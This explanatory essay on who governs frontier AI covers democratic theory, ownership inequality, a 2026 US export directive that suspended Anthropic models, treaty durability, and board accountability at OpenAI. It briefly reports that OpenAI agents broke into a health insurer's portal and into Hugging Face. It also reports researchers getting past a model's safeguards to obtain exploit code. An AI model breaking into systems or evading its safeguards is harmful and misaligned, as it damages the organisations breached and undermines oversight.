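When Trump and Xi agreed on "joint guardrails" in Shenzhen, they represented about a fifth of the world's people. The other four-fifths have no vote in the United States, no say in Beijing and, in most cases, no frontier AI company at home. Whether that makes American or Chinese control illegitimate, or only unfortunate for everyone else, is an old question in democratic theory.

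### Should everyone affected have a say?

Under a Roman legal maxim from Justinian's code, what touches everyone alike needs everyone's approval. Political theorists now call this the all-affected principle, meaning that anyone a decision affects should have some influence over it. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was probably the best general rule for deciding whom a democracy should include, though he noticed its odd consequences. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

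*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) uses a Neal Stephenson novel to illustrate the problem. In the novel, a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the sky to cool the planet, which gives some countries better weather and others worse storms. The countries that are harmed have no vote in Texas, so they send spies, and one country sends soldiers. Foreigners are in much the same position when a company in California trains a dangerous model.

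Robert Goodin took the principle furthest in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He argued that nobody can limit the vote to the people a decision actually affects, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide. The electorate therefore has to include everyone whom any option might affect, which for most important decisions means nearly everyone alive. Giving them all a vote sounds absurd for a zoning dispute, but much less so for a choice about whether to build something that might kill everybody. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), Goodin argues that an ideal democracy could give everyone a vote but should still limit which matters people may vote on.

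*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's broad reading is the only coherent one, but concludes that the principle, read that way, can't do its original job of drawing boundaries between electorates. A rival principle would include only the people a government commands. By that test, a Kenyan farmer has a claim against Washington when its laws bind her, but not when American AI companies put her at risk. Among the contributors Fung and Gray introduce, Anna Stilz argues that letting outsiders vote can wreck a community's ability to govern itself, and that voting protects minorities poorly anyway. Joseph Carens, writing about immigration, thinks the content of a decision matters more than who takes part in it.

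Stilz and Carens have a strong point about AI. In a worldwide vote on American AI companies, Americans would have 4.2% of the votes, and they would never accept the result. But the argument doesn't excuse a country that ignores foreigners, because it replaces their claim to vote with a claim to protection from certain harms, which somebody still has to enforce. Washington could also give foreigners milder forms of influence than a vote, by requiring officials to study a decision's effects on them and giving them a right to speak before officials decide.

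### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom argues that a government project would be less inclusive than his open global investment model. By his figures, a US national project would exclude 95.8% of the world's people and the countries that produce 74% of world output. He compares this with share ownership using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything.

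The Gini calculation starts by ordering people from the smallest stake to the largest and plotting the cumulative share they hold. For a US project in which every American has an equal stake, the line stays at zero for 95.8% of humanity and then climbs to 1. The region under the line is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so its area is 0.021. The Gini coefficient is 1 minus twice that area, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the figure for world share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. He takes the figure for wealth, 0.89, and raises it slightly because the rich own an even larger part of the world's shares than of its wealth.

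The gap is smaller than it looks. If a fraction of humanity shares control equally and everyone else has none, the Gini coefficient is 1 minus that fraction. A project would therefore score 0.91 if 9% of people held equal stakes, which is roughly the share of the world's population living in the nine founding countries of Forethought's joint project. A Chinese national project would score 0.83 if all citizens had equal influence, an assumption as generous as the one Bostrom makes for Americans. By this measure it would be fairer than worldwide shareholding, but few people outside China would find that reassuring.

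By his estimate, foreigners own only about a fifth of all American shares. The richest tenth of Americans own nearly nine-tenths of the rest. If ownership of AI companies followed the same pattern, and the richest tenth of foreigners split the foreign fifth equally, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.96, the same as for the national project. Bostrom's model would be more equal than this only if the company deliberately sold its shares more widely, as he recommends.

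Shareholding also gives richer people more votes. The richest 1% own almost half the world's wealth, so they would cast at least that proportion of the votes if everyone invested alike. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, consider whether votes should instead vary with how much a decision affects each person. In a decision that might cause human extinction, a farmer with no savings has as much to lose as a billionaire, but shareholding gives her no vote. Fund managers also cast many savers' votes for them, which further weakens the link between votes and how much people are affected. Bostrom compares fund managers to elected representatives, but most savers choose an index fund because it is cheap, whereas voters choose representatives to make political decisions.

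Bostrom is more convincing about money. Governments around the world would tax dividends and capital gains, and competition between several AI companies would pass some of the profit to customers. Sovereign wealth funds and charities could buy shares for people too poor to invest. Bostrom always compares an arrangement with its realistic alternative, and a poor country would probably get less from an American Manhattan Project for AI.

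### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Outsiders' own opinions are harder to summarise. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) covers 25 countries:

| Regulator | Median who trust it | Median who don't | Where trust is high | Where trust is low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% | Germany and the Netherlands, about 70% | Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, a third or less |
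| United States | 37% | 48% | Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya, 60% or more | Most of Europe |
| China | 27% | 60% | Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, where more people trust it than don't | United States, 13%; Japan, 7% |

People trusted their own governments slightly more than any of these, with a median of 55% (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*). Indians were the most trusting and Greeks the least. Americans were almost evenly split, with 44% trusting their own country and 47% not.

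The EU came out ahead although it has no company at the frontier. Perhaps people trust it because it regulates AI without owning much of it, but the answers also track how people feel about the country or bloc overall. In Turkey, 57% of those who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, against 12% of those who didn't. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted it, against 15% on the left. Probably few of these people were comparing regulators' competence. Respondents were also asked whether each power would regulate AI "effectively", and someone could think the United States able to do so and still doubt that it would consider Kenyans.

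IT-Online reports that Pew finished its interviews in June 2025. That was a year before the United States gave people in other countries a much stronger reason to form an opinion. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 still relied on Pew's figures, according to dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*.

### Eighteen days in June

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI that explicitly did not require licensing. A week later, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, which finds and fixes security flaws in important software. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit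 a flaw.

On Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its older models kept working.

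The US government and Anthropic disagree about whether the danger justified the export controls. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's own tests, in which every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. The government left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on sale, and Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that the order therefore did little for security and gave OpenAI an advantage.

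Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. On June 26 the US government gave some American organisations access to Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, when Glasswing's foreign partners and some American ones were still waiting for access, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In its announcement, Anthropic promised the US government early access to future models, staff to help test them and a share of its computing power. It made no similar promise to any other government, although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5 before its release.

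Foreign users were lucky that Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, because Americans lost access too and could complain to their senators. If AI companies start verifying nationality, a future order could cut off foreigners alone, and Washington would face much less pressure to reverse it.

### What allied governments did

*Dependence Day?* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, calls the order the arrival of a long-feared "kill switch". The European Commission warned that such measures must "not be discriminatory", The Decoder reported. In Britain, the member of parliament Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, according to Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026). The following week President Macron hosted the G7 summit in Evian, with Amodei and Altman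 present, and led talks on giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes this as a search for European access, so he was asking for an exemption that would leave the United States with the power to refuse.

Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel and India all belong to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance meant to tie friendly countries into a shared supply chain for chips and AI. The order still treated their citizens the same as Chinese citizens.

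People in other countries can also benefit when Washington restricts a model. A hospital in Lyon runs much of the same software as one in Boston, and both are safer if criminals can't use Mythos 5. But Fortune (2026) reported that European businesses were unsettled because a foreign government could cut off systems they relied on every day, with no warning and no appeal. Anthropic raised a similar objection. It thinks a government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent procedure.

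### A licence nobody outside can read

The practice continued after the order ended. On June 26 OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it would release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI did not want this to become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm. Officials cleared a broad release in July and finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in early August, but did not publish the framework.

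In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive American think tank, argues that these steps amount to licensing without a statute. He allows that another administration might legitimately have restricted Mythos too, but objects that secret rules would let a president favour one company, or give one American party's campaign a better model than the other's. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare that October, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, a question that matters more to people outside the United States. Nobody outside the process could tell. A British minister might therefore have to ask Washington whether a company may show Britain's own testers a model that British hospitals will use.

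Americans can challenge this arrangement through the courts and through Congress, which changes hands in January 2027, while foreign governments can mostly only ask for changes. Görgen, who follows these talks from the perspective of the Global South, adds that foreign governments were not included when the companies agreed to the White House accord in September, or in the laboratories' talks on a standards body. Under the accord, no foreign authority will receive the auditors' reports, not even Australia's, though an OpenAI agent had broken into the portal of the country's health insurer.

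### What outsiders can do instead

Building models at home is the most popular answer in Europe. On June 3, days before the cut-off, the European Commission proposed tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Its wider technology package aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade, though the Commission has not said who will pay. Mistral, the continent's strongest developer, was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $23 billion, about a hundredth of what Anthropic was seeking by September. A European model would free its users from the risk of an American shutdown, but it would still run mostly on American-designed chips, which Washington already restricts. Its users would also depend on their own government, which will worry some of them more than depending on Washington.

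More developers could also mean more danger. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a third team can raise the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. In one early reaction that pointed toward a race, Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised his country for putting safety ahead of competitive AI. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, doubted in Nolan's report that closing a gap of a few percentage points was worth an all-out race. She would prefer Europe to build smaller, more efficient models and work with like-minded countries.

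Sharing computers would spread the cost. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool capacity with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. The United States and China together have about 90% of the world's AI computing, so even a large consortium would start far behind. Its members would depend on each other instead of Washington, especially on whichever hosted the data centres. That arrangement is better if the members are roughly equal, which they would not be in Forethought's joint project, with its 52% American stake.

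A country that wants a capable model can now download a Chinese one, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. RANE expects American restrictions to help Chinese developers sell abroad. But users have no say over what the developer trained the model to do or avoid, and hidden behaviour is hard to find. Beijing could also stop its companies from publishing the next version. Anyone who wants to attack a country that uses the model can download it too.

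Buying shares in an AI company protects a foreign country's income better than its access to the technology. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, had invested in Anthropic, but Singaporeans still lost access to Fable 5 on June 12, along with everyone else. Founders with extra votes may be able to outvote foreign shareholders, and the American government can limit their holdings or force them to sell. Bostrom concedes that the United States might restrict sales of the best AI and that China would probably continue its own projects even if it held a large stake. He claims only that a share in the profits might make rivals somewhat less desperate.

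Unlike these options, a treaty could give outsiders the right to be notified, given reasons and heard before a cut-off. But they would still depend on the stronger party keeping its word. Trade rules already contain a national security exception, and the United States maintains that it alone may judge when the exception applies. An AI treaty with the same clause would not have changed anything in June.

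Outsiders would do better if Washington stood to lose something by breaking the treaty, and a few of them could make that happen. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. If Washington cut off Europe's access to models, Europe could in principle stop supplying the machines. But ASML makes the light sources for those machines in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate by cutting off the supply.

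## Which commitments survive a change of leadership?

A president who signs an AI treaty will usually leave office before the treaty matters most. Companies also change hands, and international bodies lose members. Anyone choosing a steward for AI needs to know how easily new leaders could break its promises.

### Why good plans get dropped

Even a well-meaning leader who never leaves office may break a promise. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a plan can be best when a government announces it but no longer best once people have acted on it. Economists call this time inconsistency. For example, a government can announce that it will never pay for dams on a flood plain where nobody ought to build. But if people build houses there anyway, the dams become worth the money. People know this, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the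 dams.

Bostrom's host government, which promises never to nationalise the AGI company, has the same problem. Suppose the public would gain $300 billion if investors built the company and kept it, and $400 billion if the government seized it once it succeeded. By then seizure is the better choice, despite the promise. Investors can foresee this, so they build nothing and the public gains nothing. A government that could bind itself to its promise would end up $300 billion better off than one free to make the best choice each time.

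In Kydland and Prescott's model, policymakers who decide afresh each time do worse because they treat people's earlier choices as settled and ignore how expected policy shaped those choices. Kydland and Prescott suggested simple rules, so that everyone can see a deviation, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. Congress might, for example, pass economic rules that take effect only two years later. But AI changes too fast for a two-year delay, and a government in an AI race could call almost anything an emergency.

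### What made the English Crown pay its debts

A credible commitment is a promise that would be hard or damaging for the promiser to break later. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) traces how English governments learned to make one. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for a year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the money, and his lenders did not get it back until 1628. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and kings could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term government loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% by the 1730s.

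Some economic historians doubt that the revolution of 1688 changed so much. Gregory Clark found in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996) that returns on private investments hardly responded to it. His finding is stronger evidence against the claim that the revolution made England rich than against the claim that it made the Crown a better borrower.

North and Weingast thought that reputation alone rarely keeps rulers honest, because a ruler fighting for survival cares little about future loans. Someone who expected to lose a race to AGI might likewise care little about keeping a safety promise. Medieval kings also turned on their lenders once they had found others. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews after Italian merchants began lending on a larger scale, much as the merchant in Hardin's story kept the officer's money once he could expect no more from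 him.

After 1688, lenders to the English Crown were safer because it could not break its word without the consent of people it didn't control. Suppose that after every election, each body with a say over a promise has an even chance of wanting to drop it. If one body can drop it alone, the promise has a 6% chance of surviving four elections. If three independent bodies must all agree to drop it, the chance is 59%. But if one party controls all three and they vote together, the chance falls back to 6%.

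### American AI policy since 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which ordered officials to review everything done under the old order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy.

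Trump then changed direction himself. In December 2025 he signed an order seeking a "minimally burdensome" national framework that would supersede restrictive state laws, according to *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry* (2026). By June 2026 he was asking companies for early access to their most capable models. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) called this a fundamental shift from his hands-off approach. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the June order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order he had revoked.

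US policy on advanced AI changed several times after January 2025 under a single president, and companies had little idea what to expect. An earlier draft of the June order asked for 90 days of access and the final version for 30, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. In September Trump signed another order alongside the industry accord, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

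A secret policy is even harder to rely on. The government's framework for testing frontier models was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so officials could rewrite it without the public noticing.

State laws have been harder to remove. A president cannot repeal one by executive order, so the December order threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of some federal broadband money. California's law on frontier AI took effect the next month anyway.

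### Two safety institutes

The US AI Safety Institute, which tests new models, survived the revocation of Biden's order because it had a separate legal foundation (The Conference Board, 2025), but it did not keep its independence. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and narrowed its focus to national security and industry standards. In April 2026 a new director, Collin Burns, lasted less than a week. Sources told the *Washington Post* that officials had pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which the administration was fighting in court. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that by November the centre had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research,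 and had staff reporting to the White House.

Britain's institute has fared better, though it has no stronger legal protection. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set it up in November 2023 without a statute. Labour won power the following July and kept the institute. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work, but it went on testing models and publishing results. It survived because both parties wanted it, and its future depends on later governments wanting it too.

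### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. To change it, the European Commission must propose an amendment, which then needs the approval of a majority of the European Parliament and at least 15 of the 27 national governments, representing 65% of the EU's population. Since the act passed, a new Parliament and a new Commission have taken office and several countries have changed governments, and the act is still law.

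The EU has delayed parts of its AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, which were due to apply from August 2026. The following May, negotiators for the Parliament and the governments agreed to put them off until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Industry had lobbied for a delay. The duties on developers of general-purpose models, which matter more for catastrophic risk, have applied since August 2025. Companies and campaigners had about six months to argue over the delay in public, a chance nobody had when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

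### Leaving treaties

Most countries can leave most treaties without anyone's permission, but they rarely do. The law professor Laurence Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded since 1945, or 3.5%, had lost any members. Withdrawals from formal international organisations are also rare. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, writing for the political science site Good Authority, count 387 between 1914 and 2022, and about half of the countries that left later came back.

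An average over thousands of treaties says little about the one country that any AI treaty would most need. The United States has repeatedly left agreements that an earlier president joined:

- **The Iran nuclear deal.** President Obama never submitted the 2015 deal to the Senate as a treaty. That March, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Trump did so in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits.
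- **The Paris climate agreement.** No country could give notice to leave during the first three years, and the notice then took a year. Trump announced his decision in June 2017, but the United States was not out until November 4, 2020, the day after he lost the election. President Biden rejoined within four months. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect a year later.
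- **The World Health Organization.** Trump gave a year's notice in July 2020, and Biden cancelled it. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the United States left the next January, though it had not paid all its dues, as Congress had required when it approved membership in 1948.

On January 7, 2026, Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 more international bodies. These included the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved. The American constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but doesn't say who may end one, and presidents have done it alone. In December 2023, however, Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could protect an AI treaty the same way, though no court has tested the NATO rule.

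Political science research gives a more favourable picture of democracies' promises than this history does. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied two-country military alliances between 1919 and 2001. They found that non-democracies were more likely to break an alliance before its agreed end when a new leader drew support from different groups than the previous leader had. In democracies, such changes had no effect. McGillivray and Smith (2004), in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States*, found that new leaders also disrupt trade more in autocracies than in democracies.

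*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) argues that the way democracies choose leaders and make policy limits both the desire and the opportunity to change course. This explanation fits American alliances, which the Senate approved, better than the Iran nuclear deal or the Paris agreement, which presidents accepted on their own authority. It also assumes a working legislature, and Congress's ability to check the president has fallen further than any other part of V-Dem's democracy score for the United States. Xi Jinping has led the Chinese Communist Party since 2012, so no change of leader has yet tested China's promises about AI.

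### Companies that change hands

When Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders got Google to promise that their technology would not go to the military. In February 2025 Google dropped its company-wide pledge not to build AI for weapons. Demis Hassabis, one of those founders, helped write the post announcing the change. The sale had given Google the final decision, but by 2025 Hassabis no longer insisted on the promise.

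Elon Musk's xAI changed even more quickly. Musk founded it in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The company had given up that status by May 2024, but the public learned of it only in August 2025, from CNBC. In February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, took over xAI. Musk controlled both companies, so there was no independent owner to insist that xAI keep its earlier commitments.

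OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2019 it created a company whose first investors could earn no more than 100 times what they put in. In December 2024 it announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control. After the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, questioned the plan, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in charge. When the company became a public benefit corporation that October, the nonprofit kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint the directors, but the company dropped its commitment to cap profits. Even legal control can fail in a crisis, as the nonprofit's board found in 2023 when it dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back within days.

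Extra votes let a founder protect a company from takeovers, but they don't stop the founder from changing his or her mind. Mark Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of Meta's shares but has about 60% of the votes, so the other shareholders can't outvote him. In July 2024 he published an essay arguing that Meta should release its models openly. A year later he wrote that it would have to be careful about what it released.

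### Who must agree, and who gets a warning

| Commitment | Who had to agree before it could change | Warning that others got |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 executive order | The president | A campaign pledge six months earlier |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, the Parliament and at least 15 governments | About six months of public negotiation |
| Paris agreement | The president | One year, after an initial three-year lock |
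| Iran nuclear deal | The president | None required |
| A company's safety framework | The company's own leaders | Usually none |
| OpenAI's nonprofit control and profit cap | Its board and investors, with two attorneys general able to object | Ten months |

Whether a commitment survived depended more on the type of promise than on the type of steward. OpenAI, a private company, faced more people who could object than the US president did when he abandoned the Iran deal. A safety framework and an executive order are about equally easy to drop, so a company that says it will follow "government policy" makes its commitment little more secure. The Paris agreement's long notice period for withdrawal also helped somewhat by keeping the first American absence under four months.

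International bodies are vulnerable because any member can leave on its own, even though changing the rules usually takes the agreement of many. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say that a founding member's departure can hasten an organisation's collapse. An AI treaty could survive the departure of a typical member, but not that of the United States or China.

### When the promise is a mistake

Making commitments hard to reverse also preserves bad ones. If three independent bodies must agree before a rule can change, a harmful rule has the same 59% chance of surviving four elections as a good one. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Legislators expected this threshold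 to go out of date, so they let the Commission adjust it without reopening the whole act.

Easy exits can also make treaties stronger. Helfer argues that more governments will join a treaty, and accept more demanding terms, if they know they can leave when it turns out badly. Opinio Juris' *In Praise of Treaty Denunciations* (2005) compares this to the older idea that breaking a contract is sometimes good for the economy. But if leaving is too easy, members hesitate to rely on one another. China, for example, would be unlikely to close a data centre in return for an American promise that could lapse in a week.

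Lawmakers could make safety promises about frontier AI easier to tighten than to loosen. A single regulator might be able to halt a training run, while restarting it would need the agreement of both the regulator and a court. This suits cases where wrongly going ahead could be irreversible and wrongly pausing mostly causes delay. It suits them less if a rival abroad uses the delay to take the lead, and a long pause would also hold up medical research that depends on the model. It would help if each halt ended after, say, six months unless the court renewed it.

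## Elections, shareholders, customers and treaties as means of accountability

Even a promise that is hard to break needs someone who can detect a breach and punish it. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, say accountability exists when some people have a recognised right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose a sanction if they haven't. Judging them requires information about their conduct. Bombing another country's laboratory may restrain its government, but it isn't accountability in this sense, because nobody gave the bomber the right to judge.

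Accountability also works after the fact. Impeachment, for example, punishes a president who has already done wrong, whereas a president's veto stops a bad law before it takes effect. For a catastrophe that kills millions, a penalty afterwards has almost no use except as a deterrent. It makes more sense to penalize the smaller failures that tend to come first, such as a skipped test or a stolen password.

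People also disagree about who has the right to hold an institution accountable. Grant and Keohane distinguish those who delegate power from those affected by its use. The World Bank is fairly accountable to the governments that fund it but much less so to the poor people its projects affect, so its officials consider it accountable and its critics don't. An AI company is in a similar position, with investors as the funders and everyone else as the people affected.

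The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people let down by an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or complain and vote, which he called voice. Nigeria's railways had puzzled him because they stayed bad even though shippers could switch to lorries. The state covered the railways' losses, so losing customers put little pressure on them to improve, and the customers who would have complained loudest had already left.

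### What the midterms decided

Elections are the main way citizens have a say. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, lists the powers this gives them: investigating, bargaining over spending, legislating and blocking nominees. President Trump keeps his veto. On the morning after the vote, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought the Democrats might reach 56 senators and 261 representatives. Even then, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto.

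Voters expressed their views most clearly on data centres. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts 41 local ballot measures on them across ten states, 40 of which went against the industry. Most ballots had no such measure, but Democrats who campaigned against data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

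It is less clear that AI decided the races for Congress. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites exit polls in which a majority called data centres a top issue. Hashim thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) support Hashim's view. Most Republicans opposed a data centre in their own community but mostly voted Republican anyway.

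Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records it rated as boosting AI. That count means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who won. If four in five House Republicans were boosters, we would expect about 12 of any 15 to be boosters.

According to the same article, the two parties' average positions were close on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and differed clearly only on data centres. A voter who worried mainly about losing control of AI therefore had little basis for choosing between them. Campaigners tied data centres to living costs, so people who voted against data centres may have been voting about electricity bills. Such votes could still slow AI. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that moratoria might affect about 45% of the data centre capacity American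 companies plan to add.

Most Republicans backed by the AI industry's super PACs (campaign groups that can spend without limit) lost, including the PACs' biggest bet, in South Carolina, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. These losses offer some reassurance to anyone who took Olson's argument about small, rich groups as conclusive. But according to Gage's figures, groups that want tighter rules spent $44.4 million and the industry's side spent $27.9 million, so the bigger spenders won, and Republicans were losing everywhere.

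### Do voters punish particular decisions?

Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki (2022), in *Congressional Representation*, traced votes in Congress on 44 bills between 2006 and 2018 and asked constituents how they thought their representative had voted. A one-standard-deviation increase in constituents' perceived agreement with their representative could raise the representative's net approval by 35 percentage points. The effect on a whole district's vote was much smaller, because districts are mixed and a vote that pleases some constituents displeases others.

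Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, compared 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws with the results of referendums on the same laws. Legislators voted with the majority in their district 66% of the time. When their ideology conflicted with their district's majority, they followed their ideology 72% of the time. Legislators in close districts, or free to run again, were no more likely than others to vote with their district. Citizens had forced these laws to a referendum, so legislators may match their voters more often on ordinary bills.

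Giving voters more information doesn't obviously help them hold politicians to account. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports coordinated randomised trials in several countries, which found no evidence overall that typical non-partisan campaigns about politicians' performance changed how people voted.

Elections work mostly by selecting people who already agree with their voters, and only weakly by making officeholders fear being voted out. For AI, candidates' existing beliefs therefore matter more than the threat of losing the next election.

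### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

Unlike voters, a company's board can act at once. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had a duty to the company's mission of benefiting humanity, not to its investors. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

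The board had a standard to judge Altman by and the power to dismiss him, but it never told staff or the public what it knew. Two years later, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. A law firm that reviewed the affair for the new board found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

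In Hirschman's terms, the employees' threat of exit prevailed over the directors' voice. Many of those employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at more than $80 billion. Only Adam D'Angelo remains from the board that dismissed Altman, according to Inside Philanthropy, and he now sits on the committee that reviews safety.

### Who can overrule whom now

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company, as OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* explains. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release, and members may not consider stockholders' financial interests when deciding. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the company's 2025 restructuring, wants the committee to use this power, which it says the committee "supposedly" has. The foundation appoints directors, but others can help remove them.

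The foundation also owns a large stake in OpenAI, worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. A halt that knocked 10% off OpenAI's value would therefore have cost the foundation $13 billion it could otherwise give away. According to Not For Private Gain, the arrangement's most significant test came nine months after the restructuring, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked at the government's AI testing centre, has joined the foundation's board and its safety committee. The OpenAI Foundation says he will also be a non-voting observer on the company's board, so at least one person will both see the company's decisions and have a say in stopping them.

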